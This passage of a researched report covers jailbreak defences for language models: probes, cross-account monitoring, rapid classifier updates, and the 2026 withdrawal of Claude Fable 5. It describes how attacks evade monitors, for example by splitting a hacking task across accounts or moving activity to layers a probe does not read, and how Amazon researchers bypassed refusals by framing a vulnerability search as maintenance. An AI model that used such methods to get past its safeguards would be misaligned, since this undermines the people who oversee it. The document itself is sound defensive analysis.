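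Even so, their findings informed the probes that Google now runs against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, and live traffic can be quite different. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, thresholds set to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 2% of them in one test and 18.7% in another.

It is also unclear how much harder a probe is to deceive than an ordinary classifier. Anthropic claims that an attacker can manipulate a model's final output far more easily than its internal activity. But *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found that detectors that read a single fixed layer are brittle against an attacker who knows how they work, because the attack can shift the telltale activity to layers they don't read. This is a greater concern for Google's design than for Anthropic's,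 which performed better in tests the more layers it read.

### Monitoring batches of traffic

In February 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that an automated search can find jailbreaks that defeat Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The institute doubts that defences that judge one interaction at a time will cope well, and it recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, its conference paper on the work, explains that such monitoring could work because the search sets off a relatively large number of flags before it finds a successful jailbreak. The provider therefore has a record of the failed attempts, even though the finished jailbreak may look harmless to the classifier.

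Red-teamers continued to find universal jailbreaks quickly. According to CNAS, UK AISI took six hours in April to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Such attacks help explain the safety margin on Anthropic's Fable 5.

Researchers first developed monitoring of this kind to protect image classifiers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes two older methods. One stores each account's recent queries and flags accounts whose queries are too similar. The other counts queries that fall close to the classifier's threshold, because an attacker looking for a way past it will send many of them. Both have weaknesses. Harmless queries can also be very similar, as stills from a security camera are, and an attacker can split queries between several accounts.

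Simply adding up suspicion over one conversation does not work well either. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested such a monitor on 6,000 conversations with six models. It detected only 12% of the successful jailbreaks and flagged 15% of the harmless conversations, so flagging 15% of all conversations at random would have caught more attacks. The monitor relied on attacks becoming more harmful from turn to turn, but the attackers had split their task into polite requests, none of which looked worse than the one before.

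A more promising design compares conversations across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, studied attackers who divide a hacking task among many accounts so that each part looks like routine programming. Their monitor works as follows:

1. An ordinary classifier gives each new request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its subject, so that conversations on similar subjects get similar lists.
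3. The monitor assigns the conversation to the nearest existing cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, and the monitor adds up their highest scores.
5. If the total passes a threshold, or if the new request is very suspicious by itself, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to block the request.

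Suppose the provider normally investigates a conversation that scores above 0.8. It would miss five conversations from five accounts that each score 0.4. If they fall into one cluster with a threshold of 1.5, their total of 2.0 triggers a review. The monitor can compare conversations quickly because it checks each new one against the centre of each cluster rather than against every earlier conversation.

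In simulated traffic, this monitor caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a standard one, and it added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. Brown and colleagues then let testers with full knowledge of the system attack it for two months and used the results to improve it. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts. UK AISI's recommendation relies on the same behaviour, since an automated search tries many versions of one text.

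The simulation was much easier than a real service because its harmless conversations outnumbered the attacks by only 10 or 100 to 1, while a provider may have 100,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrowed as they added harmless traffic. A large provider would also have many more innocent clusters, such as a class of students working on the same security exercise. It would need people or a very good model to tell these apart from a campaign.

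Batch monitoring also requires stored requests, which some customers' contracts forbid the provider to keep. It can be useful even when it catches an attacker late, because the provider can retrain its classifier on the attacker's cluster of requests, which includes the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

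## Updating a safeguard from a few observed jailbreaks

A provider may first learn of a new jailbreak from a single prompt in a researcher's report or a public post, rather than from a cluster of logged requests. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection a provider can build from so little evidence. Attackers had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, therefore proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking the whole class after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a filter that nobody can beat.

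### Turning one attack into a thousand

Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, simulates a provider that learns of attacks after release. It uses six known jailbreak strategies, including encoded text, requests hidden in code, and conversations that drift towards a forbidden topic. For each strategy, the researchers built three sets of attacks, each from different forbidden requests. The defence could learn from examples in the first set. The second set tested it on the same strategy, and the third tested it on a new variant, such as a different cipher. The attacks targeted GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind Llama Guard 2, an open classifier from Meta that screens prompts.

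All the defences began by multiplying the examples, which the researchers call jailbreak proliferation:

1. A language model reads a successful attack and summarises its strategy.
2. It writes a new attack that applies this strategy to a different forbidden request.
3. It repeats this until there have been 1,000 attempts for each strategy, spread evenly over many forbidden requests.
4. The defence receives the results along with the original examples and a collection of harmless prompts.

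A classifier trained on one attack about identity theft might learn only to recognise identity theft. It is more likely to learn the attack's strategy if it is trained on a thousand attacks that use that strategy on different subjects. However, generating attacks also produces some harmless requests. One asked how to use household items to build a device that would warn a community of an emergency. A classifier trained on such examples may start to block harmless requests.

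The researchers compared five ways of using this material:

| Defence | What it does with the examples | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Trains Llama Guard further on attacks and harmless prompts | Best on both test sets |
| Text patterns | Has a language model write search patterns that match the attacks | Strong on the same kind of attack, much weaker on variants |
| Embedding classifier | Converts prompts into lists of numbers and trains a simple classifier on them | Lost much of its effect on variants |
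| Examples in the prompt | Shows Llama Guard the five most similar known attacks before it judges | Lost less of its effect on variants |
| Added reminder | Appends a safety reminder to the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on variants, gained little from extra examples |

With one observed example per strategy, the fine-tuned classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for new variants. These reductions are relative, so if an attack and its variant each used to work half the time, the attack would now work 0.2% of the time and the variant 3.2%.

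Much of this reduction came from proliferation, which means generating variants of the observed attacks. Across both test sets, the attack success rate was 12% when the classifier was trained only on the observed attacks and about 1.3% when it was also trained on the variants. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants lowered the success rate by about 40%, though a more capable model didn't always help.

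A patient attacker could still succeed at a rate of 1.3%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once, though the provider would also have up to 100 chances to notice the attack.

All five defences refused more harmless prompts than before. Peng and colleagues graph the increase without giving numbers, and consider it acceptable. The fine-tuned classifier had the smallest increase, but the test favoured it. The researchers had set its threshold to keep the old refusal rate on the training data, and its harmless training prompts came from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations they also used to measure refusals. They acknowledge that the classifier may partly have adapted to WildChat. For a provider with 10 million requests a day, even a rise of 0.1 percentage points would mean 10,000 more refusals daily.

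The researchers also chose the variants in advance, so nobody designed attacks against the updated classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the updates work may be able to design jailbreaks that evade them.

### What the provider must already know

The benchmark gives the defence attacks that are known to have worked. This assumes that a provider can recognise a jailbroken answer afterwards, perhaps with a check too slow or expensive to run while the customer waits. The provider may never notice a technique that a few careful people keep to themselves. Peng and colleagues expect monitoring to work better if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use methods similar to those of malicious users.

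The provider also has to check that each report is genuine. In the experiment, a language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Reports from the public will include mistakes, and a few may be malicious. Suppose someone reports a nurse's question about overdose thresholds as a jailbreak. If the provider doesn't check it, proliferation could turn one false report into a thousand training examples, and the classifier would begin to refuse similar questions from nurses. The experiment did not test the effect of false reports. Reproducing each attack before training on it would catch many of them, but it takes time.

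Even a perfect update can't retract answers that attackers already have, so the method suits harms that require many exchanges over a long period. If one answer is enough to cause serious damage, the provider can't rely on updating the safeguard quickly after a jailbreak.

### How response time changes the risk

A simple measure of exposure is

*exposure = harmful successes per day × days until the fix*

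If a jailbreak yields a steady 20 harmful answers a day, a fix after ten days allows 200 and a fix after one day allows 20. Speed would matter far more if the jailbreak spread online. If the daily number started at 20 and doubled every day, the total after ten days would be 20,460.

Exposure begins when misuse starts, which may be long before the provider hears of it. If a jailbreak is misused for ten days, nine before anyone notices and one during the repair, halving the repair time reduces exposure by only 5%.

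Fixes also leak. The next table applies the reductions from *Rapid Response* to the steady example over 100 days:

| Fix | Successes before the fix | Successes afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10, blocks 99.6% | 200 | 7 | 207 |
| Day 1, blocks 93.6% | 20 | 127 | 147 |
| Day 1, blocks 99.6% | 20 | 8 | 28 |

The quick, incomplete fix results in fewer harmful answers overall than the slow, thorough one, but with the quick fix, most of the harmful answers come after its release. A provider would do best to release a rough fix immediately and keep improving it.

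Counting answers treats them all as equally harmful. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, instead estimate how many harmful projects succeed. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some limit, and theirs concerns an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer estimates the risk in four steps:

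1. Testers attack the safeguards, and the developer records how long they need to get a given number of harmful requests answered.
2. It adds this time to the time the project would take with an unguarded model. If a novice needs 30 answers and can use three a day, the project takes 10 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice has on day 50 the chance of success that an unguarded model would have given on day 10.
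3. Experts estimate how long novices would persist. Many may give up before day 50.
4. The developer multiplies the number of attempts per year, the damage from a success, and the average chance of success. It then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

To account for response time, the researchers simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. Risk rose gradually, because people who had already started still needed time to finish. In their example, risk took three months to pass the limit, so a developer that acted within one month would be in time. If no repair worked, the developer could restrict access to the model.

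Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on the numbers they chose. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to try it, which is doubtful if the jailbreak becomes famous. Clymer and colleagues say a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such fast harms as an open problem.

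Their imaginary developer also retrains its classifiers and its main model on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. That would be very fast for the main model, given the retesting it needs.

A daily patch is hard to test fairly because a tester with a universal jailbreak could get every test question answered in one afternoon, while a real attacker might have use for only three answers a day before the patch arrives. The developer therefore updates the system during the test after 24 hours or three successful answers, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can give several edited copies of each one to different testers to measure more reliably how well the patch works.

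### Updates without a human in the loop

Later methods try to shorten the delay by detecting attacks and updating the safeguard automatically. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) developed *AdaptiveGuard* with Transurban, a toll-road company that runs a customer-service assistant. AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier that treats unfamiliar prompts as possible attacks. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers and uses them to measure how far the prompt is from typical safe and unsafe prompts in its training data. If a prompt is farther from both than 99% of the training prompts were, the system flags it as unfamiliar and updates itself.

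In a test with 1,050 jailbreak prompts and 954 ordinary ones, AdaptiveGuard's detector found 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. AdaptiveGuard then typically needed two examples of a new attack to reach its best detection rate, while Llama Guard needed four. One attack took AdaptiveGuard 38 examples, and it learned more slowly from encoded text and requests in Zulu.

The precision looks good because over half the test prompts were attacks. The figures imply about 33 false flags among the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At 10 million requests a day, that would be 350,000 harmless prompts flagged. A prompt might be unfamiliar only because it is in another language or contains a long pasted document, and the classifier's main training data contained only prompts under 100 characters. Yang and colleagues ran the updates on jailbreaks that the detector had correctly identified,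 so the test doesn't show what happens when the system learns to block harmless prompts it has mistaken for attacks.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights of all its models unchanged. It keeps a searchable library of known jailbreak prompts, summaries of published attack methods, and examples of jailbroken answers. One language model agent checks each prompt against the library, and another checks the answer. When the second agent catches an attack that the first missed, the system can add the prompt to the library.

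On ChatGLM3-6B, an open model, the input agent detected 93.1% of jailbreaks and the two agents together detected 93.9%. The system wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for the newer Llama Guard 4. When the researchers started it without stored knowledge, its input detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. The system did worse against two types of attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, detecting 70% to 91% of these jailbreaks depending on the target model. All three target models were old, and the researchers chose them for their weak protection.

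The feedback loop also misses most of the jailbreaks it should use. Of the jailbreaks that had definitely worked and got past the input agent, the output agent caught only 15.9%. The other 84% would add nothing to the library unless someone found them another way.

GuardrailAgent is too slow and expensive to check every request to a large API. On average, it took 6.8 seconds to check the prompt and another 3.6 seconds to check the answer. The researchers attribute most of the delay to calls to an outside model. A request that passed through both checks cost about $0.009, or $90,000 a day for an API that handles 10 million requests a day. A provider could use the system as a second stage, as Anthropic does with its larger classifier. If 5% of traffic reached it, the daily cost would be $4,500.

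### When a new fix weakens an old one

Training a classifier on a new attack changes weights that it also uses to recognise old attacks, so it may get worse at catching them. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Software engineers guard against similar problems with regression testing, which means rerunning previously passed tests after every change.

Yang and colleagues tested whether learning a new attack made AdaptiveGuard worse at classifying ordinary safe and unsafe prompts. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, its F1 score on these prompts was still about 85% after the update. Retraining the whole classifier lowered the score to 80%. They reset the classifier before each new attack, so the test did not show whether earlier fixes interfere with later ones.

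They also trained one classifier on ten attacks in sequence without resetting it. It detected every test prompt, or 98% on average when training on each attack stopped early. They conclude that the classifier still detects earlier attacks after later updates. However, they describe scoring each attack after its own update, which would show only that the classifier learned that attack. A full regression test would retest the first attack after the second update, the first two after the third, and so on. For ten attacks, that adds 45 scores, which would reveal any forgetting.

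A provider can reduce the risk of a classifier forgetting earlier fixes by keeping every old attack in the training set. Peng and colleagues trained their classifier on all their attack strategies together, so it had no earlier fix to forget. Keeping old attacks means the provider has to store them and do more training with each update. Where contracts limit how long it can keep customers' prompts, generated variants may help if they contain no customer data.

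Adding an entry to GuardrailAgent's library doesn't erase the others. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also stores safety rules outside the model, without changing its weights. But as such a collection grows, a harmless prompt is more likely to resemble one of its entries. Chang and colleagues attribute most of their false positives to cautious matching of this kind. A regression test for such a system should therefore include harmless prompts as well as old attacks.

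### Quick patches and long-term training

Google has described fixing jailbreaks as slow work. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, ask users to report unsafe content through the feedback tools in Google's products. The tools record details such as the model version, which Google's teams use to diagnose the problem and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, quote a similar statement from Google that fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

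The two sides are describing different fixes. Google's description fits changes to the model itself, which take time to train and test, while the reply fits updates to a separate classifier. Google already runs classifiers of this kind, in the form of probes, against cyber misuse. It could update a classifier within days and still use the same reports to train the next model.

But the evidence for fast repair comes mostly from experiments, not deployed systems. In *Rapid Response*, a "class" meant one known strategy and a prepared variant of it. In January 2024, OpenAI took five days to close the gap in its repetition filter that Dropbox had reported. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during its public challenge in February 2025, so the challenge did not test how quickly Anthropic could respond.

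Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that policymakers and the public can't see how quickly companies respond. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. In its experience, companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model. If that time were measured only from the day of the report, it would leave out any earlier misuse.

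## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Providers normally decide for themselves how soon to fix a reported jailbreak. In June 2026 the US government forced the timing on Anthropic by imposing export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers, trained a new classifier and restored access 19 days later. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the United States had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

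### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, on 9 June. It made Fable 5 available to the public with classifiers that block most work on cyberattacks. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and supplies much of its computing power. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether that request prompted the tests.

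On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. The department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

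Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, when the government let a set of US organisations use it again on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Unnamed people on each side gave conflicting accounts of the hours before the order. Officials said they had spent nearly 24 hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the government had given no sign before the warning that it saw a threat to national security. Both accounts could be partly true if officials argued about a jailbreak for a day and raised national security only at the end.

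### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, read the Amazon paper because Anthropic asked for her opinion. She describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave several models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary maintenance. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair works.

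In its statement of 12 June, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), Anthropic mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had written code to demonstrate how a flaw could be exploited. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, but these may be the same code. A script that checks a repair often has to attempt the attack that the repair should stop, so an attacker can use the same script against unrepaired machines.

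### The government's case against Anthropic

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, defended the order in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) report his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Fable 5 is built on Mythos, which Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate as a cyberweapon.
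2. Guardrails separate the public model from those unrestricted abilities.
3. A "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government found a way around the guardrails.
4. The administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he refused.
5. The government therefore acted, reluctantly, and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of it is second-hand.

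Anthropic's own figures support the claim that the underlying model is unusually dangerous, at least for exploiting flaws. In its *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 without safeguards turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into full working exploits in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the older model available to the public. On a second exploitation test, Mythos 5 captured 78% of the available stages, compared with 34% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos 5 had a much smaller lead over Opus 4.8 at reproducing a known flaw from a description, succeeding 83.8% of the time compared with 78.1%.

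Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, the letter calls Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The test results fit this description for finding vulnerabilities but not for exploiting them, at least compared with publicly available models.

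Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got past the guardrails, but there is disagreement over how much they gained by it. Anthropic reran the report's tasks on other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The report included one exploit demonstration, and all eight models Anthropic lists for it produced the exploit too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

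These results are good evidence that the answers in the report gave an attacker nothing new, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because the test code contained flaws that were already known or that the researchers had planted. Testing on that code could not show whether the same approach would have led Fable 5 to flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but describes no test on harder code.

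Stamos's letter also says that the issue exists in other leading models, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The letter had over 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June and nearly 150 two days later. The number of signatures adds little support for this claim, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon paper.

An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. This reasoning treats the underlying model's full ability as the danger, regardless of what a particular jailbreak unlocks. It would justify withdrawing Fable 5 over any jailbreak, however trivial, and Anthropic had said at launch that people would find jailbreaks.

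Amodei probably did refuse to withdraw the model. He told officials that the bypass was narrow, and Anthropic said in its statement that a finding of this kind should not be cause for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It is less clear that he refused to fix the bypass, because Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. If that was the real deadline, a fix was not a realistic alternative to withdrawal.

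Moussouris thought the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, because defenders need a model that repairs code and tests the repair. Anthropic found a way to block the technique within 18 days, but the block hindered defenders much as she had predicted.

### Whether withdrawal was proportionate

Someone could accept everything Sacks said about the bypass and still object to the order, because it also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who used it for defence. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," Stamos told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown, and French politicians called for less dependence on American models.

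Others questioned the motive for the order. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Senator Mark Warner asked whether the order was based on objective security concerns, according to CyberScoop. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier dispute.

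The government may also have had a reason that it did not give Anthropic. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Good evidence of misuse would make the order much easier to defend, but officials have not made that case in public.

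CNAS puts much of the blame on the lack of a standing process. There was no agreement on how severe the jailbreak was when the Commerce Department acted, and there was still none two weeks later. CNAS also lists measures short of removing a model from the market, such as limiting access to people who have verified their identity. Such verification might have let Anthropic keep offering Fable 5 to US citizens during the ban.

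### The safety margin and the four kinds of cyber use

Anthropic called the Amazon finding a borderline case because of where it sets its classifiers' threshold. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and nearly all dangerous ones score above 70. If the provider blocks only scores above 70, an attacker can get an answer by rewording a request so that its score drops from 80 to 65. If it blocks everything above 40, the same 15-point drop works only for requests that started at 55 or below, which are probably harmless.

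The band between 40 and 70 is the safety margin. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, which in this invented example might mean blocking everything above 25. A weak jailbreak then lowers a request's score only into the margin, where the request is still blocked. A jailbreak strong enough to lower a score from 90 to 10 would still get through, and the margin also blocks many honest requests.

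After the model returned, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Two cover "dual use" work, which can help either attackers or defenders depending on who is doing it.

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
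| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging a program | Allow it, with occasional false positives |

Most of what Amazon obtained fits the low-risk category. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic argues that even Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. That is a good reason to consider the leak minor, but the classifiers still let through something they were supposed to block.

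The categories are also hard to apply to searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic wants to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find, and to be more lenient with the rest. But a request to examine a file can look the same in either case, because nobody knows how well hidden a vulnerability is until someone has found it. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

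### How Anthropic repaired Fable 5

Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the two-stage design of Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe followed by a separate classifier. To train the original version, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges, added jailbreaks generated by automated attackers, and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier that targets the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

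When the system blocks a request to Fable 5, it notifies the user and has Opus 4.8 answer instead. According to the Anthropic system card, Fable 5 already fell back to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces at launch, so this rerouting was not part of the repair.

With rerouting, a programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier still gets help, though from a weaker model. The provider can therefore tolerate a wider safety margin, with more false positives, than if it refused those requests.

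The method is only as safe as the older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get models to complete short offensive tasks. It succeeded on 57% of them with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5, although some tasks were simple and had defensive uses. Opus 4.8 was also among the models that could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so someone who tries the reported technique now may get much the same answer from it, unless its own safeguards block the request. If Anthropic is right that the findings were harmless, this does no damage, but the repair also took little away from attackers.

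Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained during the first release that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

### What the 99% does not measure

The 99% figure applies to one technique and does not cover variants, such as the repeated phrases that got past OpenAI's filter against repeated words. Anthropic does not say how many attempts the figure is based on or how much they differed from Amazon's prompts.

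Even if only 1% of attempts get through, a persistent attacker will probably succeed eventually. Anthropic responds that when an attempt does get through, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. This claim matters as much as the percentage, but Anthropic gives no figures for it.

The 99% figure also does not reflect how often the new classifier blocks legitimate requests, since a classifier that blocked every request about code would score 100%. Anthropic did not publish a false positive rate for the classifier alongside the figure.

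For long tasks, the timing of a block also matters. In one exploitation test, the launch safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (just over 99%), but only after an average of 27 turns. The system card does not report how much useful work the model had done by then.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new versions and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes the phrase to CAISI, but the wording comes from Anthropic's post, which gives no test results. Because the praise also covers the old safeguards, it doesn't show how much the repair improved them. If CAISI holds that view, it is hard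 to reconcile with the Commerce Department's decision to act against the original version.

### Whether testers had found a universal jailbreak

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that no testers had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But the system card it had published three days earlier includes UK AISI's account of breaking the safeguards within hours. The card gives these results for the main tests:

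| Tester | System attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | Answers to single questions within hours, and some steps of longer attacks after about two more days |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | No successful jailbreak in 2,000 submissions |
| Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, with no universal jailbreak |

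The card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. Anthropic's test tasks ranged from a few actions to long interactions. UK AISI's jailbreak got the model to answer offensive cyber questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The institute then extended the jailbreak to tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps. The model sometimes produced several malicious actions in a row, but the institute could not reliably get it to complete a long task.

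Anthropic's statement was correct by the card's definition. The jailbreak for single questions might have counted as universal by the looser definition that CNAS uses, in which the same added text works on many different requests. A reader of the statement alone would not have learned that this jailbreak existed.

Anthropic also said in the statement that it had not received a disclosure of even a concerning narrow jailbreak "that led to a harmful result." This is harder to reconcile with the card, because UK AISI had by then reported malicious actions by the model. Anthropic didn't explain the apparent discrepancy in the statement. It may have meant only disclosures made after release, or it may not have counted an incomplete attack as a harmful result.

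UK AISI's results were interim, and it was still modifying its attack when Fable 5 came out. It also warned against using the hours it had spent to compare the robustness of these safeguards with others, because the testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

The bounty figures are also hard to interpret because participants had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single requests, and Fable 5 answered none of them. This result is weak evidence about new techniques, as UK AISI's success shows. On 30 June, Anthropic still said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

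### What changed afterwards

When Anthropic announced the model's return, it promised that a team would monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also opened a programme for such reports on HackerOne and began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but this promise does not cover the time needed for confirmation.

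Anthropic also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the appropriate parts of the US government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The commitments set no deadline for notification and do not define "significant". They might not have prevented the June dispute, because Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the government himself, and a channel monitored day and night helps only if the person with the finding uses it.

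Complaints about false positives continued after the return. In July, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that block defenders and waste computing power. The system card reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API, but this does not refute her criticism, because the test predates the new classifier and covers many policy areas besides cybersecurity. The test also ran with rerouting switched on, so a request that Fable 5 passed to Opus 4.8 may have counted as answered.

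Anthropic loosened one of the disputed restrictions with its next models. Claude Opus 5, released in July, has the same safeguards as Fable 5 except that it lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders normally have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often have only the binary. Opus 5 is also substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it finds, which makes it less risky to allow source code searches.

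In September, within about three months of the order, Anthropic allowed the same kind of search in Fable 5.1, whose underlying model is in the Mythos class. Anthropic was now permitting most of what Amazon had needed a bypass to obtain. The company also reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That does not rule out a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak can work on many tasks and still give attackers little that they could not get elsewhere.

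## Scales for rating the severity of a jailbreak

In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. When the company and the US government argued over the jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, "critical" and "minor" had no agreed meaning for jailbreaks. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since each published a scale that defines such terms, but only for cyberattacks.

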